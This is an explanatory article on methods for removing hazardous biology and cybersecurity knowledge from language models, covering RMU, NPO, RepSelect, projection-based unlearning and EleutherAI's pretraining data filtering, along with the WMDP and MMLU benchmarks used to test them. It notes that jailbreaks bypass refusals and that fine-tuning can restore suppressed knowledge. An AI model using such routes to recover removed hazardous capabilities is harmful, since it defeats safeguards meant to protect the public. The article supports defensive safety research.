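# Removing dangerous capabilities from language models while preserving general capability

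## What removing a capability means and how it is tested

Capability removal is the attempt to change a large language model so that it lacks a dangerous ability but keeps its useful ones. Much knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same model, in identical words, how a bacterial toxin damages human cells. Developers mostly train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, so researchers have asked whether they can remove the dangerous ability altogether. The answer depends on separability, the degree to which one ability can be removed without harming the others.

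### How a model comes to have an ability

A language model is a large formula for predicting the next piece of text, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that formula. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI, have 6.9 billion weights. The weights aren't labeled by subject, and what a model has learned about a subject such as virology is usually spread across a great many of them.

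In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model on a very large body of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. EleutherAI pretrained its models on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining.

Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model on example conversations and ratings of its answers, and the model usually learns to decline harmful requests at this stage.

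Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen body of text, and it is usually far shorter than pretraining. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model and fine-tune it, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who can fine-tune it.

### Knowledge and skill

Capability covers both knowledge and skill. Knowledge consists of facts and procedures that someone could write down, while skill is the ability to complete a task that takes many steps. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) gives an early example of a model with knowledge but not the matching skill. OpenAI's GPT-3 could describe the order of operations in arithmetic but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

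The gap between knowledge and skill matters for dangerous subjects because building a weapon takes both. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper behind a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) caution that a model may have the relevant facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into the necessary sequence of steps. Skill might also make up for missing facts. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may reconstruct a deleted capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. They expect deletion to work best on identifiable data points, such as one person's private details, and much less well on capabilities.

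Knowledge is much easier to test than skill. An examiner can list facts and ask for them one by one, but nobody has a comparable list for a skill such as finding software flaws. Much of the experimental evidence therefore concerns knowledge, and further argument is needed to apply it to skills.

### Removal and suppression

If a capability has been removed from a model, no prompt can elicit it. If it has only been suppressed, it no longer shows in the model's outputs, but what underlies it remains in the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates the two by where a method acts. Removal methods aim to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on the model's parameters, while suppression methods target its outputs. Researchers confusingly call both "unlearning", a term for further training or editing of a finished model that is meant to erase chosen knowledge,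 whether or not it succeeds.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Take a fact that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. The process has fully removed the fact if and only if

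I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the treated weights reveal about the answer. In plain words, if the organisation had started in 1949 instead of 1948, the treated weights would look no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training.

*Position* (2026), which objects to loose use of the word "unlearning", sets a different standard. It compares the treated model with one trained on everything except the unwanted data. A model can meet this standard perfectly and still know some of the unwanted information, because other documents may contain it or allow a reader to infer it. Retraining a large model from scratch for the comparison is computationally infeasible, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out, so most studies use indirect measures. EleutherAI is an exception because its model, at 6.9 billion parameters, was small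 enough to train in both filtered and unfiltered versions.

Researchers usually measure removal indirectly, with a test score, but a low score alone does not show that the model has lost the knowledge. A model that falls to the level of guessing on a virology exam may have lost the facts. It may also still contain them but refuse to give them, a possibility that Li and colleagues raise themselves. Or its internal processing may be disrupted whenever virology comes up, so that intact facts never reach the output. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that researchers most often use as a baseline, works by causing this kind of disruption. The score is about the same in all three cases. When WMDP came out, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Time that it is easy to test whether a model readily answers questions, and much harder to establish that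 the information is no longer in the model.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that methods which alter the weights treat answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence of what knowledge remains. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) provides some direct evidence against that assumption from image classifiers. It examined networks treated with 12 unlearning methods, looking for internal features of the supposedly forgotten class, and found that much of the forgotten information could be restored after most of the methods. Image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so the result suggests, but does not prove, that language models can also retain knowledge after unlearning.

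Suppression may be enough for some purposes. The review *SoK* (2025) calls it the more pragmatic option, since true removal often means modifying all the parameters and may damage the model. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. How hard depends on who holds the weights, because someone who can only send prompts to a closed model has far fewer ways to undo suppression than someone who can retrain an open-weight model.

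### The forget set, the retain set and three measures

Every experiment needs a forget set, the material or ability to be removed, and a retain set, the material or ability to be kept. The retain set is needed because a developer could make a model forget virology by replacing its weights with random numbers, but the model would lose its English too. Both terms cover training text and test questions. Li and colleagues used papers from PubMed, the medical literature database, as the forget set for biology, and passages from GitHub, the software repository, as the forget set for cybersecurity. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They wanted the method to remove a whole domain from limited samples, so they did not train on the test questions.

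Three measures recur in the experiments.

**Multiple-choice accuracy against chance.** On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses blindly will score about 25%, so scores near 25% have to be read with an error margin. On a test of 1,200 questions, pure guessing scores within about 2.5 points of 25% in 19 cases out of 20, so 28% is slightly better than guessing. Deeb and Roger, with 157 test questions and two runs, put their margin at up to 5.5 points, so in their tests 28% would be indistinguishable from guessing. A score well below 25% is also suspicious, because a model that reliably avoids the correct option must have some information about which option it is.

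**Loss on domain text.** Loss measures how badly a model predicts a passage. For a passage of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens),

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 (in natural logarithms); at one quarter it is 1.39. Loss moves smoothly where exam scores jump, and it does not depend on the format of a question. It also averages over everything in the passage, grammar and harmless words included, and suppression can raise it just as removal can.

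**The training needed to restore the ability** is measured by fine-tuning the treated model and recording how much text or computation it takes for the old performance to return. This return is called relearning, and the amount of further training a safeguard withstands is called its tamper resistance. EleutherAI, for example, fine-tuned its filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant papers and checked whether they still scored below the unfiltered model. Compute slowdown, a measure for filtered models, expresses a similar idea in terms of pretraining compute. Of the three measures, this one bears most directly on removal, but Deeb and Roger point out that it lacks a reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 500 steps of training, an experimenter can't tell from that number alone whether 500 is few or many.

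### The standard instruments: WMDP and MMLU

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a training-data company, built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) with a consortium of academics and technical consultants, at a cost of more than $200,000. The experts first worked out how a model might help an attacker in biology, cybersecurity or chemistry, then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The first version had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. In April 2024 the maintainers dropped some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little dual-use potential, according to release notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. WMDP now has 3,668 questions, which matches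 the count on the *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a British government library of model tests.

The WMDP questions are proxies because a public list of dangerous questions would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues chose knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or is a component of hazardous knowledge, and had experts remove anything sensitive. One published question asks which feature of the Epstein-Barr virus researchers often exploit when they study herpesviruses. Some researchers use a whole proxy domain, replacing the dangerous subject with a harmless or less harmful one such as medicine. This lets them publish more openly. EleutherAI, for example, could publish its data and results in some detail because the knowledge it filtered out was not unsafe in itself. Any proxy requires the further inference that results on it also hold for the real hazard. Li and colleagues checked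 this inference against a private set of more hazardous biology questions and concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy.

A high score on WMDP does not show that a model is dangerous. Time reported in 2024 that GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, although research at the time suggested that it helped a would-be bioterrorist no more than the internet did. Li and colleagues put more weight on low scores and hold that a low-scoring model likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That inference is fair for a model that never learned the subject, but not for one altered to lower its score, because whether the alteration removed the knowledge is still in dispute. Deeb and Roger also found that some WMDP questions test skill and that others draw on the same piece of information, and they made a filtered version for their own work.

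Most studies test retained capability with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from the 2020 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students gathered the questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates expert performance at about 90%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still trains with Wikitext as its retain set, and tests forgetting with WMDP and retention with MMLU.

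The overall MMLU average changes little when a model gets much worse at one subject. If each subject counts equally, a fall of 40 points in virology lowers the average by only 0.7 points. Li and colleagues therefore also looked at the subjects closest to the forget set, including virology and computer security. They also tested conversation, since a model can keep its exam knowledge and still get worse at talking to people.

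### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model scores 65% on a four-choice test of hazardous knowledge. After an unlearning treatment it scores 28%, close to guessing. An experimenter then fine-tunes it on text from the same subject, and the score rises to 60%. The treatment had cost the model 65 − 28 = 37 points, and the further training brought back 60 − 28 = 32 of them:

32 / 37 ≈ 86%.

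So about 86% of the lost accuracy returned. Published recovery figures do not always use this calculation. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" divides the treated model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original stays at 65%, the hypothetical model's recovery rate is 60 / 65, or about 92%. A model that guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of 25 / 65, or about 38%, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

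These results don't show whether the treatment removed the knowledge or merely hid it. The facts may have stayed in the weights, with the fine-tuning undoing whatever kept them from the output. It is also possible that the treatment removed the facts and the fine-tuning taught them again, since the fine-tuning text came from the same subject and may have contained the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this problem with much of the published work and recommends that experimenters put as little new information into the model as they can.

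Two controls help distinguish recovered knowledge from knowledge learned during fine-tuning. The experimenter can give the same fine-tuning to a similar model that never learned the subject. If that model also reaches around 60%, it learned the subject from the fine-tuning text; if it stays near 30%, the treated model must have retained some knowledge. Deeb and Roger instead split the forgotten facts into two groups that share almost no information, retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. Any facts it recovers in the tested group cannot have come from the retraining data. This method requires facts that are independent of one another, so it does not work for a skill such as coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

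Developers have four main approaches. They can make the model unlearn dangerous knowledge after training, filter that knowledge out of the training data, confine it during training to parameters that they can later delete (localisation), or leave it in place and train the model to refuse. Researchers disagree about whether unlearned knowledge is still in the weights, whether a model kept ignorant during pretraining stays ignorant, how much useful knowledge is lost with the dangerous knowledge, and whether dangerous skills emerge from general ability regardless of what developers remove.

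## The case for erasing hazardous knowledge after training

Much of unlearning's appeal is that it starts from a finished model. A developer who finds out late that a model contains too much virology knowledge may be able to remove it with a few hundred more training steps, instead of searching hundreds of billions of tokens for the documents responsible and pretraining again. As Li and colleagues note, most people who use a model have no say in its pretraining data, but anyone with the weights can run an unlearning method.

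The main argument for erasing hazardous knowledge after training, called unlearning, is that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. Unlearning can also remove hazardous knowledge that customers add. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, an interface that lets outside software use the model, and this fine-tuning may add hazardous material. The developer can run unlearning after the fine-tuning, just before customers get access to the resulting model, to remove hazardous knowledge from any earlier stage of training.

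Vaccine researchers and security professionals need some of this knowledge, so Li and colleagues say a developer can keep both versions, offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted users. The developer would then have to verify who those users are and what they intend. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Time in 2024 that he hoped unlearning would become ubiquitous, though he wanted other safeguards as well.

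Proponents also claim that unlearning can change a model's representations of a hazard (the internal patterns of numbers that encode what the model knows about it), whereas refusal training mostly changes how the model uses them. How well a method does this depends on its design, and the simplest design does it poorly.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

The simplest design runs training backwards. Ordinary training, called gradient descent, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent moves them in the direction that raises it, using the forget set. In effect it minimises

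L_GA = E_forget[log π_θ(y | x)],

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the text y after the prompt x, and E_forget is the average over the forget set.

Training that lowers the log-probability of an unwanted answer has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in a simple classifier. Once the classifier has stopped giving the unwanted answer, the gradient for that example stays about as large as the input, so each further step moves the weights by a roughly constant amount. A language model also uses those weights for grammar, arithmetic and everything else. Its general performance drops to zero within a short run and it writes gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

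Plain gradient ascent also failed in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026). The loss on retain text exploded within tens of steps and the score for general usefulness ended at 0.000, so the method did not qualify for the main comparison of 14 methods. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that both weights and gradients can diverge under gradient ascent. Adding ordinary training on a retain set helps, and this combination, called gradient difference, is a common baseline. But in the experiments in *Stable Forgetting*, the weights still grew excessively, mainly because of the ascent term.

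Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the aim and changes the loss. Zhang and colleagues took it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They treat every text in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred partner. The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) E_forget[log(1 + r^β)], with r = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

Here π_ref is the original model's probability for the same text, so r measures how much of that probability is left. The experimenter chooses β, a positive constant. As r falls towards zero, so does the loss, which cannot go below zero.

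The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. If β is 1 and the model now gives a text one hundredth of its original probability, the factor is about 0.02, and that text has almost no further influence on training. With a very small β, NPO behaves much like gradient ascent. When β is 0.1, the factor at the same point is still about 0.77. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. They do not claim that it eliminates the drift, and they suspect that some drift is unavoidable in any attempt to reverse training.

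Negative preference optimization (NPO) was tested on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on biographies of 200 invented authors and then trained to forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to forget 10% of the data, whereas NPO with a retain term gave reasonable results at 50%. This is a real advance, but the biographies are easier to remove than hazardous knowledge such as virology, because the model learned them recently from a small and fully known body of text, while it learns virology throughout pretraining from documents that nobody has listed.

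NPO and gradient ascent are also both limited by training on the model's output probabilities. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* warns that gradient ascent can raise the loss on the forget set while leaving the underlying representations largely intact. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, modifies the representations directly.

### RMU step by step

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU changes the activations at one layer.

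1. The developer makes two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a record of the original activations, and training changes the other.
2. The developer picks a layer ℓ and draws a random vector u, a list of numbers as long as the activations, scaled so that its length is 1. This vector stays the same throughout.
3. A passage from the forget set goes through the copy in training. At layer ℓ, the program measures how far each token's activations lie from c·u, a longer vector pointing the same way as u.
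4. A passage from the retain set goes through both copies, and the program measures how far apart their activations are.
5. The program adjusts the weights to shrink both distances, then repeats the process with new passages.

The full loss is

L = E_forget[(1/L_f) Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[(1/L_r) Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²].

M_updated(t) and M_frozen(t) are the activations for token t at layer ℓ in the changing copy and the frozen copy. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. L_f and L_r are the numbers of tokens in the forget and retain passages, and dividing by them keeps long passages from counting for more. The constant c sets the target vector's length, and α sets how heavily retention weighs against forgetting.

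For example, with two activations instead of thousands, if u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8). If a token in a forget passage has activations (1, 2), its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61, which training will reduce. Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, a squared distance can't fall below zero, so training can't keep lowering it without limit.

RMU is a light intervention. It changes weights only in layer ℓ and the two layers before it, and there only in the MLPs, the blocks where researchers think models store much of their factual knowledge. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues set ℓ = 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates. To remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, the program alternates between the two forget sets.

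RMU can work with a random target because, as Li and colleagues found, later layers have trouble processing very large activations from an early layer. Their first version of the method, called CUT, steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Follow-up tests showed that the effect came from the size of the activations and that their direction hardly mattered, so they switched to a random vector. The finding made the method simpler, but it also weakens the claim that RMU acts on the hazardous knowledge itself. RMU doesn't locate any particular fact, and Li and colleagues allow that it may obscure knowledge more than unlearn it.

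Li and colleagues collected general biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU performed better with Wikitext, because training on retain text too similar to the forget set restored the knowledge being removed. Wikitext does little to specify which biology knowledge to keep, which probably contributed to the sharp drops they saw in performance on introductory virology and computer security.

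### What RMU achieved on WMDP

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight chat models. The table gives accuracy before and after, in per cent. MT-Bench tests conversation, with GPT-4 grading the answers.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
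| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

In biology, RMU removed between 82% and 89% of the models' above-chance accuracy, while their MMLU scores fell by one or two points. Even the lowest biology score afterward, 30.7%, is higher than guessing would plausibly produce. Some knowledge may have survived, or the models may have picked up clues from the wording of the options.

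Earlier unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, while MMLU fell to 51.2% and the conversation score to 1.43. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of the model treated with RMU. These recovered almost none of the removed knowledge, although fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity score.

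The chemistry scores give some evidence that RMU is specific to its target. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, and accuracy on those questions stayed at 45.8% for Zephyr-7B and fell by 0.5 points for Mixtral and 3.2 for Yi. They left chemistry alone because they doubted that the benefit of removing it would outweigh the harm to general ability. According to Time, they judged hazardous chemistry to be less damaging if misused than other dangerous subjects, and harder to separate from ordinary knowledge of the field.

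These results date from 2024, and later tests on other models have been less favorable. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, combined forgetting and retained ability in one score from 0 to 1, corrected for guessing. RMU raised the score of Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40. On Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B, it changed the score by at most 0.01. Tuning may explain part of this, since they found that the best α varied widely between models and datasets.

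Their own version compares only the directions of activations, not their size, and adjusts α automatically during training. It scored higher than RMU on three models, but on Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.00, the value this measure gives when general ability falls to the level of guessing. An unlearning method that works on one model may therefore not work on another.

### Choosing where the edit goes

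RMU relies on its retain term to limit damage to general capability, but does not explicitly restrict which directions in the model's activations it disturbs. Several newer methods add such a restriction. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that older methods fail because they edit patterns shared by hazardous and harmless text.

Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how strongly a model's activations vary along them. When Sondej and colleagues translated the strongest directions for the biology forget set into words, they got broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", along with "the" and "in". Weaker directions responded to narrow laboratory topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions for the forget set also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on harmless text. Of the weight changes within the directions the researchers analysed, 33 to 41% went into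 those 50 with the older methods, compared with about 6% with RepSelect.

One of their measurements fits the argument less well. Variation on forget text is 3.6 to 4.3 times variation on retain text in the strongest directions, but only 1.3 or 1.4 times in the weakest, so by this measure the strong directions are more distinctive of the forget set. The figures give better support to the claim that editing strong directions is disruptive than to the claim that the weak ones belong only to the hazard.

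RepSelect begins by fine-tuning a small temporary add-on (a LoRA adapter) on the forget set, so that the unwanted behaviour shows itself fully. With the adapter in place, the program goes through the forget set once and adds up the gradient-ascent updates without applying them. It then finds the 512 strongest directions in the total and weakens them. For a vector a, such as an activation that contributes to the update, the rule is

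a′ = a − Σ_i (1 − λ_min/λ_i) ⟨a, v_i⟩ v_i,

where v_i is the i-th direction, λ_i is its strength, λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512, and ⟨a, v_i⟩ is the amount of a that lies along v_i. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its share, and everything outside the 512 stays as it was. Finally the program applies the filtered update in a single step and discards the adapter. RepSelect is thus a form of gradient ascent, but one step leaves no room for the runaway growth that ruins the plain version.

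Sondej and colleagues tested three models, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, on five datasets. They compared methods at the same small amount of disruption to ordinary text. They found that, after an attempt at relearning, RepSelect had reduced the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods. MMLU scores stayed within 1 to 2% of the original. Under the same limit on disruption, NPO and RMU barely reduced the probability of the unwanted answers about hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B.

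A RepSelect run reportedly takes 5 to 20 minutes, compared with a median of 5 hours for the older methods. Those 5 hours cover a search over 30 trials of about ten minutes each, so RepSelect saves time by needing almost no search.

### Protecting the harmless neighbours of a hazard

Ronchetti (2026) argues in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* that a retain set of general text may protect trivia and everyday coding, but not the legitimate work closest to the hazard, such as checking that a software patch fixes a security flaw. His method therefore collects harmless queries that each resemble a hazardous one, and keeps the edit away from the activations that the harmless queries produce.

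The program runs the harmless queries through the model and records the activations h that enter a chosen layer. It finds the smallest set of directions that captures 95% of their energy, meaning their average squared size. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions, then

P = I − VVᵀ

is a projection that deletes anything lying along them (I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing). The method replaces any proposed weight change ΔW with ΔW·P. For an activation h made up entirely of protected directions, P·h = 0, so the change has no effect on it whatever. Ronchetti found that the protected directions took up on average only 8% of the dimensions in the layers he edited, which leaves 92% for unlearning.

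Projected LoRA and Closed-Form Weight Surgery are two ways to compute the change, and both keep it outside the protected space. Projected LoRA trains a small adapter by gradient ascent, with a cap on the loss to prevent collapse. Closed-Form Weight Surgery subtracts the main directions of the hazardous activations in one calculation, without training.

Results vary widely on small open-weight models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Projected LoRA cut the share of hazardous queries that Qwen3.5-4B answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, but on Gemma-3-4B the share fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Accuracy on the matched harmless queries stayed at 100% for both models. Weight surgery lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score of Granite-4.2-3B from 38.4% to 31.5%, removing about half of its margin over guessing, and lowered Gemma's from 41.1% to 39.1%. Accuracy on the harmless queries was at least 99.6% for both.

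The algebra guarantees protection only for activations that the sample queries cover, and it does not guarantee forgetting. If hazardous text produces activations that lie mostly in protected directions, the projection preserves the hazardous knowledge along with related harmless knowledge, and the edit can remove little of it. This might have happened with Gemma, although the scores alone cannot confirm it.

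Much therefore depends on which text defines the protected space. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* also uses a projection, but with Wikitext as its retain set, and reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B with slightly higher MMLU. Sondej and colleagues have moved closer to Ronchetti's approach, as their later tests favoured using the retain set instead of the forget set to find the directions to weaken.

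### Forgetting everything except a chosen subject

All these methods need examples of what to forget, and nobody can list every hazard. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), the developer instead specifies only what to keep, and the model forgets the rest.

For the forgetting part, the model generates text itself, on the theory that its own output reflects what it knows. Training then lowers the probability of that text, which amounts to pushing the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability. At the same time, the model trains normally on the subject to be kept. The loss is

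L = λ · E_self[log p_θ(x)] + (1 − λ) · E_retain[−log p_θ(x)],

where E_self is the average over the model's own text, p_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text x, and λ balances the two aims. The forgetting term resembles gradient ascent but has a lowest value, which it reaches when all tokens are equally likely.

Sasaki and colleagues kept either medicine or mathematics in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In the medical experiments, jailbreaks succeeded between 10.2% and 52.5% of the time on the original models and at most 0.3% of the time on the modified ones. Average accuracy on four medical exams changed by between −3.1 and +1.8 points. Part of the safety comes from an added check that returns a fixed refusal whenever the model's output is close to uniform.

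This might be a worthwhile trade-off for a hospital's question-answering tool. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits general-purpose models less well, since it removes everything outside the chosen subject, harmful or not. It also doesn't solve the hardest cases, because a developer who keeps medical knowledge also keeps whatever dangerous knowledge it contains. The harmful questions in these tests came from general collections, not from dual-use biology.

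### What would count as removal

How much a proponent has to show depends on the claim. Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models whose developers apply it as the last step, and for those models it may be enough to show that no prompt brings the knowledge out. To test this, a tester would want open-ended questions and multi-step tasks as well as multiple choice. The scores for forgetting and for retained ability should also come from the same model at the same setting, because every method here has a setting (α, λ or the size of the update) that can be adjusted to improve one score while worsening the other.

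The claim that the knowledge has left the weights needs more evidence. The model would have to pass Deeb and Roger's retraining test with independent facts, and relearn the subject no faster than a model never trained on it. For TOFU's invented authors, producing that comparison model takes only a short fine-tuning run without their biographies. For virology, it takes a second pretraining run without virology data, and a developer who had paid for that could release the second model instead.

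## The case for keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Advocates of data filtering want developers to build that second model, the one pretrained without virology, from the start. Data filtering means removing or masking chosen material in the training data. Advocates argue that a model can't reveal what it never learned. Refusal training and unlearning start from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker who undoes them may get the knowledge back. EleutherAI points out that a model without bomb-making knowledge is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses a request.

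Advocates also claim that a developer can cleanly withhold a capability only during pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026) say in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Because knowledge of a subject is spread across the weights, developers can't neatly remove it afterwards. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

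The case for filtering is stronger for facts than for behaviour. Two research groups filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI suspects that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request, whereas a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small part of the training documents. If that is right, it would explain why filtering has worked better on biology than on toxicity.

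The practical drawback of filtering is that correcting a mistake may take another pretraining run. A $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, which used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Rathi and Radford report that most frontier developers do some basic filtering, but EleutherAI complained in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. The public evidence therefore comes from a handful of experiments.

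### Filtering whole documents

The most detailed of these is *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its filter first flags documents that contain any of a list of forbidden terms, then uses a classifier to review the flagged documents.

To make the list, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that rarely occur in general text from 15,231 papers that WMDP labels as proxies for hazardous biology. In a second pass, the model checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. That left 6,178 terms, including "coronaviruses", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics". A document with fewer than two of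 them goes straight into the training data. About 8.4% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million, had two or more.

The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts can appear on the web in a lecture or an exam. The researchers therefore had another model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added web pages labelled by Llama. The classifier reads each document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is hazardous. The researchers removed the whole document if the probability for any chunk exceeded 0.0105, or just over 1%.

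The 6.9-billion-parameter models came in three main versions. One trained on unfiltered data. The "strong filter" version used the term list alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a final phase of 50 billion tokens with extra science and instruction-following text. The "weak filter" version used the same filtering in the main phase, but in annealing the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase to 4.96%. All three versions trained on the same number of tokens with the same settings, so differences between them should come from the data.

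The filter's quality depends on its precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it flags. On test documents that included web pages, the term list had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%, so it missed fewer than 2% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Harmless documents probably made up an even larger share of what the strong filter, which used the term list alone, removed from the real training data. For another version of the model, EleutherAI raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, so that it flagged only chunks it rated more likely hazardous than not. The term list and classifier together then removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the term list removed alone. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents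 the strong filter removed were harmless.

The researchers deliberately over-filtered to let through as little hazardous text as possible. Unrelated abilities hardly suffered, and EleutherAI came to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. Filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training, even when the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both phases.

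### Why the form of the test matters

The researchers measured the result with the biology questions in WMDP, but a multiple-choice score can overstate a model's knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of these questions right. Three other models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the four options. EleutherAI therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868.

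It also used a cloze test, in which the model sees only the question. A program takes the four possible answers one at a time and computes

score = (1/N) Σ log p(token | question, preceding tokens of the answer),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This is the loss on the answer with its sign reversed, and dividing by N keeps long answers from losing merely because they have more tokens.

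The model never sees the options side by side, so it can't rule out the silly ones or pick whichever sounds most carefully worded. These tricks can sometimes get someone who has never studied chemistry through a multiple-choice exam, but they don't help with finishing a sentence about chemistry unaided. The researchers left out questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076.

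The table gives accuracy in per cent. Chance is 25% in every column.

| Model | Multiple choice, all questions | Multiple choice, shortcut questions dropped | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 |

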